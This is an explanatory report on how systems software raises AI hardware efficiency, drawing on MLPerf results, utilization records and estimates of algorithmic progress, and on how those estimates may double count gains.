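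ScaleRL's curve gives a rough idea of what that time is worth. With *B* at 2, close to the value for the full recipe, a developer who stops at *C*₍mid₎ gets 50% of the possible gain. A system twice as fast would reach 80% in the same time on the same chips. The same speedup would take a developer from 90% to only 97%. That developer would gain more from a change that raises the ceiling, such as longer attempts or a larger model.

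## How much more work has software drawn from a given chip?

On a fixed set of chips, new software has often made the same AI task run 1.2 to 3 times as fast within a year. Yet the share of peak speed that large training runs reach has risen only slowly since 2018, and one of the newest runs has one of the lowest figures. Both can be true because developers keep moving to faster chips, larger clusters and models that are harder to run efficiently, and each move lowers that share until engineers adapt the software.

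### How MLPerf works

Much of the evidence on how much software speeds up the same hardware comes from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Each test in *MLPerf Training* sets a model, a dataset and a target quality, and entrants report how long their system takes to reach the target. An entrant therefore can't win by rounding numbers so coarsely that the model learns badly.

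In the closed division, all entrants must train the same model in essentially the same way. The open division allows more changes, so results can improve for reasons unrelated to systems software. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of statements by the entrants, includes an example from the computer maker HPE, which shortened training without needing the chips to calculate faster. On a single rack, HPE cut the time for Llama 3.1 405B from 475 to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which the optimizer takes small steps. Smaller batches then cut the time to 50 minutes.

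A companion suite, MLPerf Inference, measures how fast systems run trained models. In its offline tests, the system has all the requests from the start and only throughput counts. In its server tests, requests arrive over time and the answers must meet latency limits.

Companies submit MLPerf results about twice a year, so the same hardware often reappears with newer software. But the training tests are very short. The cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 chips, or 276 chip-hours, while Reflection's pre-training of Beam took 3.2 million chip-hours. MLPerf results therefore show little about the effect of failures and restarts, which delayed Beam by several days.

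### Training gains on the same chips

In June 2026, Nvidia reported that its software had raised the speed of DeepSeek-V3 training on GB300 chips from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip in three months. That is a factor of 1.27. The company gave separate figures for most of the changes:

| Change | Gain in overall speed |
|---|---|
| Running each step without the central processor, plus new fused kernels | more than 8% |
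| Better overlap of expert traffic with arithmetic | 8% |
| Faster kernels for the router and for exchanging tokens | 5% |
| More even division of work among pipeline stages | 4% |
| Attention in 8 bits instead of 16 | not given |

The four percentages multiply to 1.27, which leaves nothing for 8-bit attention, so some of them probably overlap. The improved traffic schedule, for example, had put a heavy load on the central processor, and its full benefit came only once the processor no longer took part in each step. No single change accounts for more than about a third of the total, and several became worthwhile only because others had already sped up the rest of the work. As kernels got faster, for instance, small differences between pipeline stages began to matter more, and Nvidia's engineers reduced the imbalance to less than 1%.

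An earlier gain came more from a change in number format. GB200 systems trained Llama 3.1 405B up to 1.4 times as fast in MLPerf Training 5.1 as in 5.0, at similar scale, and Nvidia attributes much of this to moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training. The software changed the arithmetic as well as its schedule, using 4-bit circuits that the chips had from the beginning.

Other improvements between rounds are harder to attribute to software alone. The cloud company Lambda cut its time for Llama 3.1 8B from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes, but in its statement to MLCommons it credits Nvidia's latest hardware as well as its software. AMD's 3.5-fold gain on Llama 2 70B likewise came from a newer chip, a shorter number format and better software.

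All these companies sell chips or computing time, and they choose which results to publish. Nvidia in particular benefits if customers expect the chips they buy to keep getting faster. MLPerf's rules limit what a company can claim about a submitted result, but Nvidia's 1,298 and 1,648 TFLOP/s come from its own software releases, not from two official submissions.

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is a more independent test, although it also used Nvidia's software. SemiAnalysis ran benchmarks on more than 2,000 H100s. For GPT-3, a conventional model with 175 billion parameters, it reports that utilization in 16-bit training rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, so the chips did about 1.6 times as much work with no change in hardware. Nvidia had announced the H100 in 2022, so the chip and its software were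 already past their early stage.

A new generation of chips still speeds up training more than a few months of software work does. In MLPerf Training 6.1, published in November 2026, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 chips, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s. On the other six tests, it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per chip. Nvidia (2026) reports that newer software shortened three of the Vera Rubin times after the submission deadline, but MLCommons has not verified those reruns.

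### Serving gains on the same chips

Serving speeds have risen more. Nvidia compared results for GB300 systems in MLPerf Inference 5.1 with those in version 6.0, about six months later:

| Test | Tokens per second per chip, v5.1 | v6.0 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.8× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.7× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.5× |
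| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.2× |

Nvidia's headline figure, a 2.8-fold gain, is the largest of the four, and its partner Nebius achieved it. The DeepSeek-R1 server test ran at half the offline speed in the first round and at 82% of it in the second. So a factor of about 1.7 came from higher throughput in general, and another factor of about 1.7 came from losing less throughput to the server test's limits on delay. Nvidia credits faster and fewer kernels, as well as a better balance of prompts among chips. Nvidia calculated the per-chip figures by dividing each system's total by its number of chips, and they are not an official MLPerf metric.

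Serving also had more room to improve than training. DeepSeek-R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3 and uses 37 billion parameters per token, so 2,907 tokens per second require about 215 TFLOP/s. That is 10% of the 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s that Reflection gives for its GB300s. At 8,064 tokens per second, the share is 27%. These figures leave out the computation used to read prompts, but the system started well below the utilization of a typical training run.

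NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software had raised speeds by up to another 1.6 times by September 2026, in version 6.1. The two maximum gains may come from different tests, so multiplying them would be misleading.

The largest improvements come in the first weeks after a new model appears. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked the speed of public software for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the day of its release:

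| Chip | Period | Speedup | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | release to June 5, about six weeks | 1.7× | Fused 4-bit expert kernels, experts spread over more chips, better scheduling |
| Nvidia B300 | less than a week | 3× | One kernel for groups of experts, each set of experts split over four chips instead of eight |
| AMD MI355X | 26 days | over 100× | Dedicated kernels in place of slow general-purpose code, 4-bit weights |

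The B200 figure is the clearest because each user received 50 tokens per second in both measurements. Throughput rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. At 2.17 kilowatts per chip, including data center overhead, that is a rise from about 650 to 1,080 tokens per second per chip.

The hundredfold gain reflects how badly the software worked at first. On release day, an AMD chip generated only one or two tokens per second for each user. The model's 4-bit weights didn't run, so the chip had to use an 8-bit version. The first update brought the largest percentage gain, mostly by fixing obvious problems. A hundredfold gain from such a low starting point doesn't indicate how much another month of work would add.

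Early software can also run fast but produce wrong results. One kernel in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, worked only for models with an internal width of 4,096, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that had stopped the program. It then ran without an error message but corrupted the model's calculations. Shan and colleagues report that the fault went unnoticed for about a week, until SemiAnalysis supplied a fix. A speed measurement from such a period would mean little without a test of the output.

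### Utilization in large training runs

Google's researchers introduced model FLOP utilization in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They also calculated it for several earlier models. The table combines their figures with those that other developers have published, all relative to the chips' 16-bit peak:

| Model or system | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
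| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 512 V100s | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100s | 21% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3s | 33% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 2,240 A100s | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | about 32,000 H100s | 39% |
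| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 18% |

The 30% of peak speed often quoted for Megatron-LM was Nvidia's baseline on a single chip. With 512 chips, each ran at 76% of that baseline, or about 23% of peak. For Llama 4, Meta reported 390 TFLOP/s per chip. That is 39% of an H100's 16-bit peak, but the run used 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak.

Utilization roughly doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM and has shown no clear trend since. Epoch AI estimates from 22 models that utilization grows by a factor of 1.1 per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Over seven years, that rate would multiply utilization by 1.9, but the interval allows anything from no gain to a factor of 3.6. Utilization would then account for about 7% of the growth in training compute, with an interval of 0% to 12%. Epoch AI left utilization out of its main breakdown because the sample and the trend were both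 so small.

The record also leaves out most of the industry's largest recent runs, because their developers no longer publish utilization figures. Companies with poor utilization have less reason to report it, so the published average may be too high.

### Why utilization figures are hard to compare

Reflection and *CCL-Bench 1.0* calculate utilization by dividing by the 16-bit peak, while *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides by the peak for the format in use. Suppose a developer at 40% utilization switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and trains 1.5 times as fast. Utilization rises to 60% if measured against the 16-bit peak, but falls to 30% against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

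The same thing happened in SemiAnalysis's H100 tests. Utilization in 8-bit training rose from 29.5% to 39.5% during 2024 but ended the year well below the 54% of 16-bit training. SemiAnalysis probably measured the 8-bit figure against the chip's 8-bit peak, since it is so low. If so, the 8-bit run was still almost 1.5 times as fast as the 16-bit run, at about 780 TFLOP/s compared with 530. Llama 4's 39% would be 20% if measured against the 8-bit peak.

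*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out that utilization relative to the 16-bit peak can pass 100% in 4-bit training. In that case, utilization measures useful speed rather than how busy the chip is. Published peaks also differ between versions of similar chips. That paper uses a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, while Reflection uses 2,250 for a version of the B300 with a lower power limit. The choice of peak alone changes the calculated utilization by 11%.

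Model FLOP utilization leaves out recomputed operations, which causes a further discrepancy. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GB200s for which the training software reported 26% utilization while counters in the chips showed 34%. Including the recomputed operations raised the software's figure to 33%. PaLM's utilization was 46% without recomputed operations and 58% with them.

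The higher figure measures all the work the chips do, while the lower one includes only the work the model needed. If engineers find enough memory to stop recomputing earlier results, the lower figure rises even though the chips are no busier, so it is the better measure of software progress.

Even the number of necessary operations depends on convention. *Format-Aware Fusion* adds the attention step to the usual 6 FLOP per parameter, and for its 8-billion-parameter model, attention makes up 22% of the total at 8,192 tokens. A run that scores 45% with this term would score 35% without it. The formula also counts attention between all pairs of tokens, although causal attention needs only about half of those operations.

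Reflection leaves the attention step out of its operation count, which omitted only about 2% of the operations in Beam's pre-training. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives utilization of 13.7% for a later stage with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for one with 512,000. Attention takes a much larger share of the work on long documents, so part of this decline may come from the counting rule. The report warns against comparing the stages before aligning their counting methods.

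The figure also depends on the period measured. Beam reached 21% when running steadily, but slow recovery after restarts pulled the average down to 18%. The job typically lost about an hour in all to each restart, and 19 times it crashed again before regaining full speed. Many papers report only the figure for steady running.

The final version of Nvidia's benchmark processed 6,338 tokens per second per chip, or about 1,410 TFLOP/s by Reflection's way of counting. Beam's steady speed on the same type of chip was about 470 TFLOP/s, a third as much. Beam used mainly 16-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia used 8-bit for much of the work, but that could account for at most a factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.5 or more must come from the models, the networks and the amount of tuning. A chipmaker's engineers can spend months tuning one published model, while a developer training a new design has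 less time. Reflection had also just moved to a new generation of chips.

### How constant utilization hides better software

In the fixed-hardware tests, the chips and the model stay the same while the software improves, whereas in the long record of utilization all three change together.

A new chip usually lowers utilization at first. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds at 40% utilization, with 50 milliseconds spent on arithmetic and 50 on waiting for memory and other chips. A new chip doubles the speed of arithmetic but leaves the speed of memory and network links unchanged. With the same software, the step takes 25 + 50 = 75 milliseconds. Peak speed has doubled but actual speed has risen by only a third, so utilization falls to 27%. If engineers then improve the software so that the step takes 50 milliseconds, utilization returns to 40%. Someone who compared only utilization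 on the two chips would conclude that the software had not improved, although it made training 1.5 times as fast on the new chip.

Larger clusters also tend to get less work from each chip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts communication overhead at 10% to 15% when 64 chips share the model's weights, and idle time in a four-stage pipeline at 15% to 25%. Assigning machines to a 512-chip job at random, without regard to the network, can make the job two to three times slower.

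CoreWeave's results for DeepSeek-V3 show that each chip contributes less in a larger cluster. Training time fell from 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips to 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192. Four times as many chips gave only 2.7 times the speed, so each contributed 69% as much as in the 2,048-chip run, though CoreWeave calls the scaling near-linear. Some of that loss may come from larger batches, which need more data to reach the same quality. Losses are much smaller in smaller clusters, and Vera Rubin kept more than 97% of its efficiency from 256 to 1,024 chips.

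These numbers give a rough estimate of how much software must improve to hold utilization steady. According to Epoch AI, the number of chips in the largest runs grows by 1.7 times a year. If every fourfold increase cut each chip's contribution to 69%, utilization would fall by about 13% a year, and software would have to become 1.15 times as fast each year to compensate. Multiplying this by the measured growth of 1.1 times gives a total of about 1.27. This calculation overstates the effect of cluster size, because developers usually train larger models on larger clusters, which gives each chip more work between exchanges. On the other hand, it leaves out the losses from new chips.

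Newer models make utilization even harder to compare. GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B are conventional models with large matrices, which suit the chips well. Beam sends each token through a few of 256 experts per layer, so it uses smaller matrices and moves more data. A developer may accept lower utilization in return for a model that needs far less arithmetic. Beam's 18% utilization therefore doesn't show that its software was worse than PaLM's.

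### Is there a ceiling?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that optimizations of this kind cannot sustain exponential growth, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and number formats cannot go below one bit. He guesses that on fixed hardware, programmers might make careless software 20 times as fast at first, and might still find perhaps a threefold speedup many months later, after the easy improvements are gone. He rejects the idea that gains could reach 10 times after two years, 100 after four and 1,000 after six. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, but results from the fixed-hardware tests are mostly consistent with his guesses. Gains of 100 times occur only where software barely worked, and mature software has improved by factors between 1.2 and 3.

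Nvidia's own figures show that the limit is close. Its 1,648 TFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 is about 37% of the 8-bit peak, if that peak is twice Reflection's 16-bit figure. Another year of 1.27-fold gains every three months would bring it to 95%, above the 80% to 85% that Nvidia's chips usually reach in practice. At Epoch AI's slower rate of 1.1-fold a year, a developer would need about seven years to go from 40% to 80%.

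But new software can contribute a lot even when utilization rises only a little, because the relevant comparison is with the utilization developers would have had without it. In 2024, ByteDance tested its MegaScale system against Megatron-LM on the same 12,288 chips. Megatron-LM reached 41% utilization and MegaScale 55%, so MegaScale was 1.34 times as fast. Older software can do much worse. Microsoft found that the 2019 version of Megatron-LM ran below 5% of peak on two servers, which would have been too slow to train Llama 3.1 in a reasonable time.

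Byrnes accepts much of this. He compares the work to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In his example, a company has 60% utilization, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of the extra traffic, and then gets back to 60% through better software. The better software makes training 1.5 times as fast, but Byrnes would still count the result as growth in compute, because the company ends up with more chips at the same utilization.

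Utilization has a ceiling, but the gain over old software has no fixed limit, because the utilization of unimproved software keeps falling as clusters grow. This gain depends on continued growth in hardware. Even with perfect software, useful work could rise only as fast as the chips' combined peak speed, apart from a one-time gain of about a factor of two for a developer who starts at 40% utilization. If a company stopped buying chips and kept training the same kind of model, cluster growth would no longer reduce its utilization, and its engineers could add only what remained of that factor of two and of any gains from shorter number formats.

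## Do estimates of algorithmic progress include systems software?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress don't include systems software. The best-known ones measure how many FLOP it takes to train a model to a given level of capability, so software that gets the same FLOP done sooner has no effect on them. Estimates based on cost do include systems software, but they don't separate its effect from that of better algorithms, data and sometimes chips. Both kinds are called "algorithmic progress", and several of the estimates are 3 or 4 times a year, although they measure different things.

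### Estimates that count FLOP

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, estimates that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year, or 22,000 over roughly a decade. The study fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, using each one's number of parameters, amount of training data and performance at predicting text. None of these depends on how long training took, so training a model faster through higher hardware utilization would not change its entry in the dataset.

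Two years later, Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. Four studies that mainly cover pre-training have central estimates of algorithmic progress between 3 and 16 times a year, with very wide intervals, such as the 2024 study's 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. One method picks a level of capability and tracks the smallest training run that reaches it, which can give absurd results when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that fivefold difference becomes a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The other method fits a curve to all the models, but requires assumptions such as every company's algorithms being equally good at any given time. Ho's own guess, which also covers post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

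These estimates can still include systems software by mistake. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it from facts such as the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilization. If they assume 40% utilization and the true figure is 50%, they underestimate the run's compute by a fifth, and its algorithms look 1.25 times as efficient as they were. A constant error wouldn't affect the trend. But if real utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 a year while the assumption stayed fixed, measured annual progress would be too high by the same factor.

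A 4-bit operation still counts as one FLOP, so shorter number formats can make training look less efficient. A developer who switches to 4 bits and needs 18% more training to reach the same quality uses more FLOP for the same capability, even if the run finishes in half the time.

### Estimates that count money

Prices reflect systems software because getting more tokens out of each chip lets a company charge less per token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest market price at the time. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score with the best-value models fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

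Some of that came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which should sell for close to cost because any company can serve them. They then divided by the trend in hardware prices. That left a factor of about 3 a year, which they call algorithmic progress. It includes every technical change except the chips, so it counts faster kernels, better batching and 4-bit weights as well as better models.

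The paper does not separate these, but its results by quality level suggest a limit on software's contribution. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Better serving software should make weak and strong models cheaper to a similar degree. If it did, it could account for at most a 1.7-fold drop a year, or about 1.3-fold after removing a 1.3-fold gain from hardware. The real limit is probably looser, because engineers work hardest on the newest models. In MLPerf's inference tests, software alone raised speeds 1.2- to 2.8-fold in six months.

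In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the price decline to distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. A reader objected that distillation gives only a one-time gain, when companies first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a small model of fixed size keeps improving as the large model improves, so smaller and smaller models can reach a given score. That would explain why prices fell fastest at the highest performance levels.

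The estimate of 3 is also uncertain. Its 90% interval is 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on competition mathematics. The estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When all open-weight models are included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the hardware trend. The hardware adjustment is also questionable. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43, which corresponds to costs falling by 30% a year. But the title of their source refers to a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and would raise the result to about 3.5.

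Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses a broader measure, the "compute multiplier", in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). A multiplier of 2 means that a developer can get a result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million. The gain can come from a better model design or from running the model more efficiently on the hardware, and Amodei adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. He writes that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10.

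Amodei guesses that the total is now about 4 times a year. He contrasts this with 1.68 times a year from a 2020 paper by his team, which left out efficiency and hardware. That paper covered image recognition, where the FLOP needed to match a well-known 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years. Part of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from a change of definition. It isn't clear from the essay whether the 4 includes new chips as well as better use of them.

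### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. Researchers at MIT trained small language models with and without individual improvements, such as newer activation functions, optimizers and ways of encoding word order. Most of these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The researchers also tested the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. All the tested changes together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 in these small models, while multiplying the separate results would have given a factor of 21.7.

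The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, they found that error fell with training compute *C* as

Transformer error ∝ *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³  LSTM error ∝ *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as training compute increases, so its advantage is greater in larger runs. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C* to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by 10⁰·³⁹, or about 2.4.

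A second improvement also matters more in larger runs. In 2022, developers learned that they had been making models too large for the amount of training data, and began to increase the two in equal proportion. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's figure for a notable model in 2023, the results are as follows:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
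| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total corresponds to a 2.1-fold gain per year, compared with nearly threefold in the 2024 study. The largest LSTM runs used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate their lines to about 100,000 times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. The finding that the two changes dominate is less sensitive to these variations than the total is.

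If most gains grow with scale, much of the apparent yearly progress comes from larger runs rather than new ideas. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage, and so no yearly progress, when measured against ordinary Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) used the paper's earlier, higher figures to estimate progress with training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and found it about half as fast. The essay also cites studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts grows with scale, reaching 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in another, which would make even more of the gain depend on large runs.

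A different experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7. Here too, the gains did not multiply. Their product would be 44, but the newest recipe and data together cut compute by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. Patel and Han count compute as 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a faster kernel could not have changed their result. They caution that careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones.

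None of these figures includes the contribution of the software that makes large runs possible. If weaker systems software had limited developers to a tenth of the compute, they would have lost not only that compute but also, based on the slope above, a factor of 2.4 in the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that FlashAttention saves time without reducing FLOP and that tensor and pipeline parallelism make large-scale training more feasible, but it excludes both contributions from its measure. Patel and Han go further and argue that much work on models and kernels was valuable mainly because it made more compute usable.

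It's hard to say how much of the gain to credit to systems software. The Transformer's large advantage appears only in large runs, which are practical only with systems software. Without either the Transformer or the software, most of the gain would disappear, so crediting each with everything lost in its absence counts the shared part twice.

### Counting the same gain twice

A simpler form of double counting can arise when forecasters combine compute with algorithmic progress. Suppose the company in Byrnes's Red Queen example, whose utilization fell from 60% to 40% and then recovered, had doubled its cluster from 10,000 chips to 20,000:

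| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Equivalent number of fully used chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After adding chips | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After better engineering | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

The company gets twice as much work done as before, because 2 × ⅔ × 1.5 = 2. Multiplying only the factor of 2 for the chips by the 1.5 for the engineering would give 3, because it omits the one-third loss in between. After three such expansions, this mistake would give 27 instead of 8.

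In Byrnes's other example, a company buys chips that work faster on shorter number formats, and its engineers adapt the training method to use those formats, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. Anyone who tracks the chips' peak speed per dollar has already counted that gain as hardware progress. Counting it again as algorithmic progress would be a mistake, although the engineers' work was necessary to get it.

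The risk is greatest with cost-based rates such as Amodei's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth in training compute of 4.1 times a year for notable models. Multiplying this by Amodei's 4 gives growth in effective compute of about 16 times a year. But training compute already reflects utilization. If keeping chips busy accounted for a factor of 1.27 within Amodei's 4, the correct product would be about 13. The 1.27 is the rough estimate given earlier for software's total yearly contribution. Over five years, the error would grow to more than a factor of 3.

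Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure contains a lot of this. Progress of 4 times a year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes puts improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer, at less than 10-fold, and doubts that data and longer contexts can explain the rest. Readers replied that Amodei had given 4 times a year only as the current rate, and that DeepSeek and others have since introduced many methods that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did not test. One of the paper's authors agreed that several of these methods are important but said the study deliberately stopped in 2023.

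Byrnes shows how double counting could happen, but not that Amodei did it. Amodei uses the rate to judge the cost of DeepSeek-V3. At 4 times a year, he expects a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier to cost about a quarter as much. He considers DeepSeek-V3 worse than those models by a factor of 2, so he would consider a cost eight times lower normal. This comparison involves only cost and includes better engineering once. Double counting occurs only if someone multiplies the rate by a measure of compute that also includes the engineering.

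### GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the cost

Nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, combines all these gains. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPU v3 units for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per unit per hour. Nanochat scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, which cost about $73 to rent. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600 over seven years, or about 2.5 per year. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

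Byrnes suggests a split:

| Source of the gain | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Systems software and other optimizations | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| Total | 600× |

Only the total comes from the experiment. The hardware factor comes from compounding a general trend of 30% a year over seven years, not from comparing these two chips. Byrnes offers the other three factors as numbers that would fit, and says he did not check them in detail.

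The factor of 2.5 for systems software is at least plausible. The nanochat run performed about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 50% of what the H100s could have done at their 16-bit peak. If the whole factor came from higher utilization, GPT-2's training must have reached about 20% of peak, close to the 21% that Google's researchers calculated for GPT-3. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on TPUs, which usually get closer to their peak than GPUs do. If GPT-2's training had reached 33%, the factor would be only 1.5.

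Patel and Han's results suggest a different split. Their largest runs were only about four times smaller than nanochat's, and they found a combined gain of about 15 from data and model recipes, where Byrnes assumes 5 × 8 = 40. If hardware contributed a factor of 6, that would leave a factor of 6.7 for everything else. Systems software probably can't account for all of it, since that would require GPT-2 to have run at about 7.5% utilization. Some of it may come from newer training methods, such as the Muon optimizer, and some from different benchmarks.

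Later improvements to nanochat are easier to interpret because the hardware stayed the same. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and training a slightly larger model on less data cut training time by 4%, and a larger batch cut it by another 5%. A better dataset then cut it by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. At this scale, and starting from software that was already good, data helped far more than number formats. These runs used eight chips, so they provide little evidence about the software that coordinates thousands.

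### What each estimate includes

The rates below are not alternative measurements of one quantity.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | What falls | Includes systems software? | Also includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (1.5–64×) | Training compute for a given quality of text prediction | No | Model design, training methods, some data gains |
| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× (2–50×) | Training compute for a given capability | No, except through errors in estimating compute | Data, distillation, post-training |
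| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | Training FLOP for a given prediction error | No | Gains that appear only in larger runs |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Training FLOP for a given benchmark score | No | Public data and model recipes, in small runs |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3× | Price of running a model at a given score, after hardware prices | Yes, for serving | Distillation, better models |
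| Amodei | about 4× | Cost of training to a given capability | Yes | Model design, possibly new chips |
| Karpathy, nanochat | 2.5× | Cost of matching GPT-2 | Yes, on eight chips | Hardware, algorithms, data |

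## Does better infrastructure make research itself faster?

Systems software may also raise algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by letting researchers test more ideas on the same chips. The evidence is mostly spending figures, history and interviews, because hardly anyone has measured the effect directly.

### Where research compute goes

A developer tries out ideas in small training runs before committing months of chip time to a large one. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, based on a conversation with an Anthropic researcher, describes the purpose as cutting uncertainty before the large run. This trial work costs far more than the runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give figures for three companies:

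| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

Epoch AI based its OpenAI figures on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years for accounting purposes. It assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion in 2024. It then estimated the cost of the released models, assuming that the largest, GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With all three numbers at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of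 the $5 billion total.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu had to estimate what the final runs cost, mostly by assuming that pre-training reached 15% to 35% utilization. If the companies' software achieved twice the assumed utilization, the final runs cost half as much and made up half as large a share of R&D compute. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, and falls to about 12% without it.

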